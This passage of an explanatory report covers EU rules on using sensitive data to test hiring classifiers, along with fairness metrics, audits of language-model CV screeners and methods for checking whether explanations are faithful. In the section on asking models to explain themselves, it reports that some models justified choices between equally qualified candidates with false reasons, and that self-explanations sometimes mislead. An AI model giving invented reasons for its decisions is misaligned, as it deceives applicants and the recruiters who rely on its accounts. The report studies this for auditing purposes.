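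Running the test where the data is held is safer than transferring the data. The auditor writes the analysis program, and the organisation holding the data runs it in the auditor's presence and shares only totals, such as "84 of 250 recommended". The employer can also send such totals to the software company. Small groups need care, because "0 of 1" reveals one person's result. The auditor must also check, perhaps with invented records, that the program ran on the right data.

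Equality bodies can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, and the condition contains no express exception for them. It would be strange if a safeguard for applicants prevented an equality body from protecting those applicants, but the body may never need the underlying records because the totals are often enough.

Deleting the data on protected characteristics causes trouble later. Suppose the software company finds in 2028 that its classifier marks down applicants of Turkish origin. It retrains the classifier, deletes the data on origin and sells the new version. In 2029, an applicant of Turkish origin sues the employer. The employer has to show that the new version treats her group fairly, but nobody can repeat the test without the deleted data.

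Much depends on when the provider has "corrected" a bias. Retraining is only an attempt at correction, so the sensible reading is that the provider may keep the data until a second test shows that the attempt worked. If the first test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct and only the retention period counts, which is why the provider should fix that period before it starts. After deletion, it can still keep what no longer identifies anyone:

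- the totals for each group, before and after the correction
- the analysis program and the exact version of the classifier
- a description of how it selected people and asked about their origin
- the reasons it recorded under the sixth condition

A court could check the calculation from these records, but it would have to trust that the original data were sound. An auditor's signed report from the time of the test would help. If a dispute has already begun, the GDPR's separate exception for legal claims may justify keeping the data longer, though its relationship to Article 4a is unsettled. The Act also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies it supervises to retain data the Office needs to assess compliance.

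### Volunteers, synthetic CVs and guesses from names

The first condition requires a provider to consider other kinds of data before it uses Article 4a, but none of them is a full substitute.

**Volunteers** can give explicit consent and state their own origin, religion or disability. Applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, so it is better to pay people who are not applying for anything to supply a CV and answer the questions. The software company would still have to decide what to ask. Van Bekkum notes that researchers have long debated whether people should describe their own ethnicity or fit into fixed categories, and he knows of no established best practice.

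Self-selection and small samples make voluntary surveys of protected characteristics less reliable. People who distrust such surveys may have had different careers from those who answer. If the classifier recommends 30% of a group but only 60 members of that group take part, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a considerable disadvantage.

**Synthetic CVs** avoid that problem because the tester decides who belongs to which group. A set of identical profiles with different names, like the one Leininger and colleagues built, can show whether a screener reacts to a name, but not how it treats real applicants, whose schools, languages and career breaks also differ. The tester could include such differences, but would need to know how common they are in each group. Van Bekkum points out that a provider may need to rely on Article 4a even to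 create representative synthetic data, since the generator needs a sample of real people to imitate. A language model that writes the CVs can also introduce patterns of its own.

**Guessing group membership from names** can be used on real applicants and costs almost nothing. It does not reveal disability or sexual orientation, and it can be badly wrong about origin. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a German employer, and 200 of them are of Turkish origin. The classifier recommends 30% of those 200 and 40% of everyone else, a gap of 10 points. A list of Turkish names finds 160 of the 200 but also includes 90 people of other origins.

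| Group according to the list | Applicants | Recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 250 | 48 + 36 = 84 | 33.6% |
| Not on the list | 1,750 | 12 + 684 = 696 | 39.8% |

The measured gap is only 6.2 points. The errors mix the two groups and make them look more alike. If they are unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the shrinkage follows a simple formula:

measured gap = true gap × (share of Turkish origin on the list − share of Turkish origin off the list)

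Here the shares are 160/250 = 0.64 and 40/1,750 = 0.02, so the gap measured with the list is about 62% of the true gap. A tester who knew both shares could divide 6.2 by 0.62 to recover the true gap of 10 points. But to estimate the shares, the tester has to ask some people about their origin.

The correction fails when the errors are related to the decisions, which is quite likely with a text classifier. If the screener marks people down for having Turkish names, the 40 people the list missed may not be affected, because the screener does not recognise their names either. The list would then exaggerate the gap between people of Turkish origin and everyone else. Guessing sex from first names is usually more reliable, but unfamiliar foreign names cause more errors, so women from minorities are the most likely to end up in the wrong group.

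Guessing people's protected characteristics does not avoid the GDPR either. In 2022, the CJEU treated information about a person's partner as sensitive because it could indirectly reveal the person's sexual orientation. By the same logic, a column headed "probably Turkish" is data on ethnic origin even if the guess is wrong, and the provider would need to rely on Article 4a or obtain consent to create it.

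For the care-manager classifier, the software company could start by using real applicants' sex and age, and synthetic CVs to test for ethnic origin. Neither requires special-category data. It could then recruit paid volunteers. If their results suggest a disadvantage but the margin of error is too wide to confirm it, the company has good evidence that other data are not enough. It can then use Article 4a to ask a larger sample about their ethnic origin, or to infer it using a name list checked against the volunteers' answers.

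## Measuring whether a text classifier treats groups differently

To compare how its classifier treats the 1,000 women and 1,000 men in its test set, the software company needs to know which of them were suitable for the job. The old callbacks cannot settle that, because they record recruiters' habits. Suppose instead that two trained people read all 2,000 CVs by a written rule, without names or original outcomes, and judged 400 of the women and 400 of the men to be qualified. The classifier produces these results:

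| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 260 | 320 |
| Qualified but not recommended | 140 | 80 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 60 | 90 |
| Unqualified and not recommended | 540 | 510 |

### Four rates from one table

Most measures of group disparity compare fractions made from these counts:

- **selection rate** = everyone recommended / all applicants
- **true positive rate** = qualified people recommended / all qualified people
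- **false positive rate** = unqualified people recommended / all unqualified people
- **precision** = qualified people recommended / everyone recommended

A different set of 2,000 CVs would give slightly different rates, so each gap needs a margin of error. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the 95% interval is roughly:

gap ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

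For the true positive rates, the square root is √(0.65 × 0.35/400 + 0.80 × 0.20/400) = 0.031, so the margin is about 6 points either way.

| Measure | Women | Men | Men minus women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 32% | 41% | 9 points | 5 to 13 |
| True positive rate | 65% | 80% | 15 points | 9 to 21 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1 to 9 |
| Precision | 81% | 78% | −3 points | −9 to 3 |

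The classifier misses 35% of the qualified women but only 20% of the qualified men. Precision is slightly higher for women, but a vendor would be wrong to cite this as evidence that women do better. The classifier recommends women less often than men among both the qualified and the unqualified, as one would expect if a woman needed a stronger CV to reach 0.50. The women it recommends would then be slightly more likely to be qualified. The interval for the difference in precision also includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance.

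The problem barely shows in overall accuracy, which is 80% for women and 83% for men. The gap is small because the classifier's stricter treatment of women leads it to wrongly reject 60 more qualified women but correctly reject 30 more unqualified ones. **Worst-group performance**, the lowest value of a measure in any group, is more useful if the assessor picks a measure that matters to applicants. Here the worst-group true positive rate is 65%.

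All these figures hold only at the threshold of 0.50, so the company has to calculate them again if the employer changes it.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

In the test set, 40% of each sex is qualified. Real applicant pools are rarely so tidy, and when this share, the base rate, differs between groups, a classifier generally cannot have equal precision and equal error rates at once. The reason is arithmetic. With *p* as the base rate:

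precision = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

Suppose the company repairs the classifier so that both sexes have a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 15%. One customer's advert then attracts many women who are changing careers, so 40% of the male applicants are qualified but only 20% of the female applicants are. Precision is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.09) = 78% for the men and 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12) = 57% for the women. The recruiters would notice that 43% of the women the classifier recommends are unqualified, and they might start to discount its recommendations of women.

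The company could raise the women's precision to 78% and keep their true positive rate at 80% only by cutting their false positive rate to about 5.6%. Unqualified men would then be almost three times as likely as unqualified women to be recommended. A classifier that never recommended an unqualified person would avoid this conflict, but no real screener is that accurate. The same conflict arises when human recruiters do the screening.

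The company therefore has to choose a measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to report the one that looks best. The choice is partly moral, though *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* points out that the normative assumptions behind fairness measures often stay implicit. Equal true positive rates give qualified applicants the same chance of being recommended whatever their sex, provided that the judgement of who is qualified was fair. Equal precision mainly serves the recruiter, because recommended applicants are then equally likely to be qualified whatever their sex.

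### Changing only the words that mark a group

Group rates cannot reveal whether the classifier reacts to an applicant's sex or to something that differs between the sexes. A substitution test separates the two by changing only the group-marking words and scoring the text again. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, define the result for one text *x* as:

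U(*x*) = | *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*x*′) |

Here *f* is the score for the class the model originally chose, and each *x*′ is the same text rewritten for another group. The model's individual unfairness is the average of U over many texts. An assessor should also count how many decisions change and in which direction, because the formula drops the sign.

Suppose the software company replaces the names and pronouns in the 1,000 women's CVs with men's, and 12 decisions change. Even if all 12 changed from rejections to recommendations, the women's selection rate would rise only from 32.0% to 33.2%, closing 1.2 points of the 9-point gap. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than explicit gender words. Career breaks are an obvious candidate, since they are four times as common among the women and the swap doesn't remove them.

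The tester should record scores as well as decisions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India in *Can AI Judge You?*. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted every version. A yes-or-no decision that misses the loss of three requirements could also miss the effect of a name. The tester should also score some unchanged CVs twice, because a language model may give different answers to the same text. Without this baseline, random changes look like effects of the name.

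A classifier can improve on the substitution test while the gaps in its error rates between groups widen, so a company that runs only the substitution test can miss the problem. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder BERT to detect hate speech, then retrained it with extra copies of the texts in which they had swapped the group words. For race, the average substitution score fell from 3.17 to 0.50, a large improvement. But the gap in false positive rates between comments about Black and white people rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in false negative rates rose from 10 to 18 points.

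### What each figure can prove in the EU

EU equality law prescribes none of these measures, but each can support a different argument.

| Measure | CV example, women and men | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 32% and 41% | Indirect discrimination: the classifier puts women at a disadvantage | The men may have been better qualified |
| True positive rate | 65% and 80% | The same claim, after the employer has raised that objection | Someone had to decide who was qualified |
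| False positive rate | 10% and 15% | A claim where a positive result is harmful, as with a police risk score | The same |
| Precision | 81% and 78% | The employer's argument that a recommendation is equally reliable for both sexes | Women can be at a serious disadvantage even if it is equal |
| Substitution test | 12 of 1,000 decisions change | Direct discrimination: a comparable man would have done better | It misses any proxy left in the text |

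The substitution test comes close to the legal question of how the employer would have treated a man with the same CV. The 12 changes matter little to the company's statistics, but each woman whose rejection turns into a recommendation has strong evidence for her own claim. Finding no changes would not rule out direct discrimination by the classifier, because the swap left the words "maternity leave" in place.

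In an indirect discrimination case, a court will want to know whether the women and men were comparable. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* proposes a statistic called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Among the qualified applicants in the example, women are 140 of the 220 whom the classifier turned down (64%) but 260 of the 580 whom it recommended (45%). An employer would find it hard to attribute that difference to qualifications, but could still try to justify the rule that produced it.

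The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.78. A US federal guideline treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, but this rule is not EU law. A vendor that also sells in the United States may offer a passed four-fifths test as proof of fairness, but a ratio of 0.82 would give a European employer no safe harbour, and 0.78 does not establish discrimination. The test is also unreliable at this sample size, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.69 to 0.88. The gap also looks smaller when rejection rates are compared, because the classifier rejects 68% of women and 59% of men, a ratio of only 1.15.

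### Audits of language models that screen CVs

Researchers have run substitution tests on many of the language models that a company might prompt to screen CVs. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for entry-level American jobs. The profiles in a pair differed only in a name typical of Black or white Americans, and the model answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43), which fits the older fear that such models would copy the discrimination found among human recruiters. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. In a similar test of sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.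 EU law protects men too, so an assessor should report a gap in either direction.

A model can respond to names even when the average gap between groups is near zero. For GPT-oss-120b, the racial gap was only 0.16 points, but the two profiles got different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total. The model favoured the White name in 1,382 of these and the Black name in 1,421, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Roy and colleagues found the same pattern with Indian surnames, some of them associated with disadvantaged castes. They found no significant effect on average, but one model gave an orthopaedic surgeon 30 points as Rahul Damor and 70 as Rahul Tiwari. Some of this variation may be random. Gao and colleagues assumed that a model in its least random mode is fully repeatable, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that this assumption is not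 safe. Still, an applicant who loses 40 points has a grievance even if the cause is random variation rather than her name.

Results also depend on what else is in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real CVs and always told the models not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the four open-weight models they tested showed racial gaps of less than about 2 points. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, one model's gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that job adverts written in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the scores of female candidates. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's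 group, which a CV would not normally contain, so this result may not carry over to a real screener.

Newer models may do better. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no name effect in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero. But their prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under that condition.

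This null result is useful because the study also checked whether its test could detect bias, by planting artificial disparities in the data and trying to recover them. The test estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but it estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval that included zero. A report of "no bias found" should always state how large a disparity the test could have missed. The study also nearly produced a false alarm when its instructions were reworded. Black names seemed to do much worse, but only because they happened to be on weaker applications. The effect vanished once both groups had the same applications.

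The form of the question put to a model can itself create a disparity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 CVs for jobs in Sydney that differed only in an "additional information" section hinting at the applicant's background. When they forced nine models to choose between two CVs, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39 against the Anglo applicants, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The models were mostly picking whichever CV came first. When the models were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. When the models scored each CV separately, any shared effect of background was under 0.13 points out of 100.

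By contrast, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports disparities in a similar experiment in Singapore. The researchers took 100 CVs without names and varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest four ethnic groups and two sexes. Across 18 models, CVs suggesting Chinese or white applicants generally did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian ones. When the models compared each version with a neutral CV, with ties allowed, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by about 6.5 points on average.

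Spoken languages probably explain part of the disagreement. Chen and Xiao gave every applicant the same language entry, whereas Tan and colleagues varied it. In an extra test where language was the only difference, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language. A European care home may therefore need a separate substitution test for CV entries such as "Turkish (native)", even if the screener receives no names.

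None of these audits tested a finished product with a customer's own adverts, instructions and threshold. The threshold alone can change the results. Roy and colleagues asked the same models for a score out of 100 and, separately, for a decision. The score that best separated "shortlist" from "reject" was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An assessor should use the published results to decide what to test, then test the system as the employer will use it.

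### Court documents and emergency cases

In legal text, the disadvantaged group may be defined by where a case comes from or what language it is in. *FairLex*, a benchmark that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022, compared performance by attributes such as gender, age, region and language on court cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the United States, Switzerland and China. The encoders of the time often did noticeably worse for some groups, and none of the training methods meant to protect the group with the worst results did so consistently. The problem persists with newer models. Wang and colleagues tried six remedies on BERT and three kinds of prompt on the language model Qwen3-4B, using online comments rather than legal text. Each remedy and prompt helped on some measures and groups and hurt on others.

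For a tool that helps judges interpret facts and law, worst-group performance is therefore a better starting point than the selection rate. The tool may give worse help to judges and parties in cases heard in a minority language, even though it doesn't select anyone.

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit includes a small test on clinical triage text. They put 40 different names on each of 12 descriptions of emergency patients and asked the five models whether to escalate the case. The models escalated 36% of the cases, with no detectable difference by name. When the models ranked four patients by priority, the test could reliably detect only an average shift of about 0.23 places or more, which is coarse for a decision where one place may matter a great deal.

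The cases were also synthetic, and only the names varied. A triage system could pass every name test and still give lower priority to patients whom staff describe as "noncompliant". This is the danger in the Chicago hospital notes. An assessor needs real notes, the patients' ethnic origin and a sound judgement of how urgent each case was to detect this. The assessor can then calculate the most important figure, which is the share of urgent patients in each group whom the system misses.

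### Small groups, combinations and languages

The gap between women and men in the CV example may hide a larger one. Suppose 50 of the 400 qualified women and 50 of the 400 qualified men are over 55.

| Qualified applicants | 55 or younger | Over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Women recommended | 238 of 350 (68%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Men recommended | 281 of 350 (80%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |

The worst rate is 65% when comparing by sex alone and 61% when comparing by age alone. Only comparing by both shows that the classifier misses more than half of the qualified older women, while age hardly matters for the men. In head-to-head comparisons, Tan and colleagues found that CVs suggesting men did better than those suggesting women among Chinese and white applicants but worse among Malay and Indian ones. Comparing all men with all women would partly cancel out these differences.

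With only 50 people, however, the 95% interval around 44% runs from about 30% to 58%. Halving that margin takes four times as many people. Comparing more groups also raises the risk of false alarms. An assessor who makes 20 comparisons at the 95% level should expect about one false alarm even from a perfectly fair classifier. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found nine gaps in favour of Black names, but two are not statistically significant after this correction.

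Applying this correction mechanically in the Article 10 bias examination would be a poor idea, because it makes a real disadvantage in a small group even harder to find. It is more sensible to treat a large uncorrected gap as a reason to collect more CVs from that group and test the gap again on the new data alone. The report should list every comparison made, so that readers can judge how surprising the worst one is.

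All the CV audits above used English, but results can differ in other languages. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that rank freelancers for a project by comparing vectors. It used pairs of profiles that were identical except for grammatical gender, such as pronouns and job titles, and measured how often both versions reached the top ten when at least one of them did. Both always did in English and Dutch, but mostly far less often in French, Spanish and German.

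| Model | English | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed (v2, large), the best at finding suitable people | 100% | 74% | 53% | 73% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 100% | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| E5 (base) | 100% | 20% | 41% | 25% |

E5 almost always placed the masculine version higher in these three languages. Arctic Embed moved people up and down the ranking without much favouring either sex, so a group comparison would have missed the instability. One of the smaller Arctic models scored 100% in Spanish, but Jouanneau and colleagues suspect it handles Spanish grammar too poorly to detect the difference.

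A company that sells its classifier in Germany therefore cannot rely on a test run in English, or on a test method designed for English. Swapping only "Anna" for "Thomas" and *sie* for *er* produces a text in which a man calls himself a *Pflegedienstleiterin*, the feminine form of "head of nursing". If the 12 changed decisions in the example came from a swap like that, the company would have to repeat the test with every gendered job title changed as well.

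## Producing explanations and testing whether they are true to the model

Group measures do not show why the classifier gave a particular rejected applicant's CV a low score. To explain the score to her truthfully, the employer needs a method that links it to the text of the CV, and some evidence that the method describes this classifier correctly. All the available methods have known weaknesses.

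### Deleting a phrase and scoring the CV again

Suppose a woman's CV scores 0.44, below the threshold of 0.50. The simplest method for explaining the score is **occlusion**, which means deleting a word or phrase, scoring the CV again and recording the change.

| Text | Score | Contribution of the deleted words |
|---|---|---|
| Full CV | 0.44 | – |
| Without "part-time, 2019 to 2022" | 0.53 | 0.44 − 0.53 = −0.09 |
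| Without "she" | 0.45 | 0.44 − 0.45 = −0.01 |

Deleting the part-time entry from the applicant's CV raises her score from 0.44 to 0.53, enough for an interview. The word "she" made almost no difference, but this does not rule out sex discrimination. The change in score is certain, but the reason for it is less clear, because the deletion also removed the job's dates and the classifier may have reacted to their absence. A careful tester would therefore also try replacing the entry with "full-time, 2019 to 2022". If the score again rises to about 0.53, the part-time hours are the likely cause. If it stays at 0.44, they probably are not.

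Occlusion can also miss a cause that appears twice. Suppose a second CV mentions part-time work in the list of jobs and again in the introduction. Deleting either mention alone leaves the score at 0.44, so each seems to contribute nothing, but deleting both raises the score to 0.53.

**SHAP**, a method from game theory, solves this problem by averaging. It adds the phrases in every possible order and averages the change each one makes when it arrives. Whichever mention comes first lowers the score from 0.53 to 0.44, and the other then changes nothing, so each gets −0.045. For a whole text, SHAP splits the score into a baseline and one contribution per word:

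score = average score + contribution of word 1 + … + contribution of word *d*

The calculation takes a lot of computation, since even twenty phrases have more than a million combinations. In practice, the software tries only a sample. **LIME**, a related method that needs less computation, scores many copies of the text with random words missing and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Even with sampling, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which used both methods on language models, limited its tests to 200 texts per dataset because of the computation required.

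### Using the model's weights, or limiting what it reads

**Gradient methods** need access to the model's weights. They calculate how much the score would change if each word's vector moved very slightly, and they can do this for all the words in roughly the time of a few ordinary runs. But replacing a word is a larger change. The vector for "full-time" may be far from the vector for "part-time", and a developer can't rely on the slope at one to predict the score at the other.

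Another option is to build the explanation into the system. One model selects a **rationale**, a few passages from the text, and a second model classifies the case from those passages alone. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) treated such systems as faithful by construction if the two models are independent. The loss in accuracy varied by task. On film reviews, the best such system scored 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for a model that read the whole review. On checking factual claims, the two kinds scored about the same.

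This guarantee covers only the second model. If a CV screener worked this way, the recruiter would know that the second model, the classifier, received only "part-time, 2019 to 2022" and two other lines, but not why the first model had selected them. The first model had access to the whole CV, so the word "she" could have influenced its selection.

### Asking the model to explain itself

A **counterfactual text** is an edited version of the original text that gets a different decision from the classifier. This form of explanation suits an applicant because it shows what would have had to be different, and the Court of Justice suggested something similar in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A developer can search for such edits or ask a language model to write them. The explanation is easy to check by running the classifier on the edited text, and it is wrong if the decision stays the same.

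*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on ten open-weight models, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own answer, and then classified the edited version. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. When the models were told to name the key evidence before editing it, their edits matched human reasoning more closely but reversed the answer less often. A prompt can therefore make explanations look better while making them less accurate.

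The easiest method is to ask a language model for its reasons, but it may give a good reason that played no part in its decision. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates. Some models described the two as equal and then justified their choice with a false claim, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Asking for reasons can also affect the decision, and Tan and colleagues found that it may amplify bias in hiring.

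Still, such reasons are not worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. Their cases included heart patients and employees who might resign. The observers were other language models, which made each prediction with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

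gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations that a model wrote about itself helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so they contained more than a plausible guess. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer. The average gain is useful to a developer, but an applicant gets only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

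*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) suggests using a language model to translate the output of a more faithful method into plain language. Someone then has to check that the translation adds and omits nothing. For the CV above, the language model could turn "−0.09" into a sentence about part-time work, and the software could check that sentence against the table before a recruiter sends it.

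### What each method costs and who could use it

| Method | Cost for one CV | Access needed | Who it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One run per word or phrase | Scores | Recruiters, and applicants once someone puts it into plain language |
| SHAP | Hundreds or thousands of runs | Scores | Developers and assessors |
| Gradients | A few runs | Model weights | Developers |
| Selected rationale | Little per CV, but the provider must build the system this way | Control over training | Recruiters |
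| Counterfactual text | A few runs per attempt | Labels are enough | Applicants |
| Written reasons | One longer answer | Labels are enough | Recruiters, as claims to check |

Judges probably need explanations they can argue with, which is hard to do with a list of word scores. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) reviews explanations that resemble legal reasoning. A system can cite the most similar precedent with the opposite outcome and point out the facts that differ. It can also state an explicit rule, which suits civil-law countries, or identify facts that would not have changed the result. A judge can argue with all of these, but a well-chosen precedent can mislead as much as a well-written reason. If the tool cites a missing warning letter as the difference between two dismissal cases, the assessor should add the letter to the file and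 see whether the output changes.

### Four tests

DeYoung and colleagues introduced two tests of faithfulness that are still in common use. Both use *s*, the model's score for the outcome it originally chose:

- **comprehensiveness** = *s*(full text) − *s*(text without the words named in the explanation)
- **sufficiency** = *s*(full text) − *s*(those words alone)

The classifier rejected the woman's CV, so *s* is the score for rejection, 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. Without the part-time entry it falls to 0.47, so comprehensiveness is 0.09. If the entry alone gets a rejection score of 0.52, sufficiency is 0.04. Comprehensiveness should be high, while sufficiency should be low because the named words alone should produce nearly the same score.

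Neither figure means much unless the vendor also reports a baseline, since deleting almost anything can change a score. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for words chosen at random. Vendors may also point out that their SHAP values add up to the score, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to add up pass this test trivially.

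The third test, **agreement with human rationales**, compares the words in the explanation with the words that people mark as the reason. A common measure divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either. People do not always mark the same words, so a single reader's marks are a poor standard. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that expertise matters, because a layperson may be convinced by a medical explanation that a doctor can see is wrong.

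The fourth test is **stability under rewording**. If the woman had written "three years at 60% of full hours", the score and the contribution should stay about the same. If the score stays at 0.44 but the contribution shrinks from −0.09 to −0.01, the explanation depends on the phrasing, and the employer should not present it as the reason. With a language model, the tester again needs repeat runs of the unchanged CV as a baseline, because both the decision and the explanation can vary between runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that a missing comma can change a language model's answer, so an unstable explanation may accurately describe an unstable model.

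Language models also complicate deletion tests, because they may refuse to classify a text with parts deleted or may fill the gaps from general knowledge. If the supplier returns only labels, the tester can count changed decisions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does, instead of measuring changes in score. Counting works best for CVs near the decision threshold.

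The tests can also contradict each other. Take the CV that mentions part-time work twice, and compare two explanations for its rejection:

| Explanation names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two part-time mentions | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| A job in retail | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The retail job ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because the other mention of part-time work still lowers the score after the first is removed. The part-time mention ranks higher on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that rankings can reverse in this way between these two tests and a third, infidelity, which checks whether the numbers in an explanation predict how the score changes. They argue that none of the tests is the correct one; the test should fit the particular claim that the explanation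 is used to make.

This helps in assessing explanations under Article 86. If an employer tells an applicant that she would have passed without the part-time entry, a deletion test is appropriate because the claim is about removing that entry. The test should delete all mentions of it together. If the employer prints "−0.09", the assessor needs to test the number itself. Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to American credit refusals, where official guidance says that lenders may not leave out any principal reason. The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 suggests a similar standard, so the assessor should look for missing reasons as well as false ones.

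### A convincing explanation that is wrong

Suppose the woman's CV also says "has not yet managed staff". An experienced recruiter marks that line as the reason to reject her for a care manager's job. Two tools then explain the score of 0.44.

| Explanation | Agreement with the recruiter | Score after deletion | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "has not yet managed staff" | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
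| "part-time, 2019 to 2022" | 0.0 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The first explanation is plausible, since the recruiter and perhaps the applicant would accept it, but it is unfaithful because the classifier ignored that line. The second is faithful, and its oddness points to a fault in the classifier. An assessor who mainly tested whether people agree with the explanations would choose the first tool and miss the fault.

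DeYoung and colleagues found a case of this in a model that read reports of clinical trials. Attention weights, which are internal numbers that show how strongly a model draws on each word, matched the passages doctors had marked far better than random scores did (0.506 compared with 0.014). Yet deleting the words with the highest weights changed the prediction no more than deleting random words. Gradients hardly matched the doctors' choices but did better on the deletion test. The model was not very accurate, which limits what we can conclude from this example, but attention also did worse than gradients or LIME on the deletion test in most of the other datasets.

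### Scoring the methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues calculated compliance scores for ten methods that work on any model. They based the scores on ratings from 1 to 5 for seven properties. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. For Article 86, they decided that an explanation must name every factor that mattered and no others, remain stable and be short. They counted resistance to manipulation as a partial requirement, with half the weight. Their formula averages the ratings within each of three categories, then averages the categories.

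| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors looks for a short rule that nearly always gives the same result, such as "if the CV says part-time, reject". RuleSHAP builds a set of rules, using SHAP values as a guide. SHAP also ranked first for the instructions and oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for the technical documentation in Article 11 (0.76).

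The averaging is flawed because it lets brevity make up for instability. Anchors ranks second even though the researchers treat stability as mandatory and give Anchors the lowest possible rating for it. An applicant could receive a short, clear rule, then a different one if the employer ran the software again. Requiring a minimum rating for each mandatory property would make more sense than averaging.

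SHAP's perfect rating for faithfulness also assumes exact values, which nobody can calculate for the hundreds of words in a CV. LIME's low rating is hard to reconcile with the text benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, in which LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of seven datasets, although the benchmark did not include SHAP. Sovrano and colleagues found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not alter the ranking, but the ratings are still judgements, and they do not cover gradients, selected rationales or reasons written by a language model. The ranking is a reasonable starting point for choosing a method, but the provider still has to test that method on its own classifier.

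### Explanation cards

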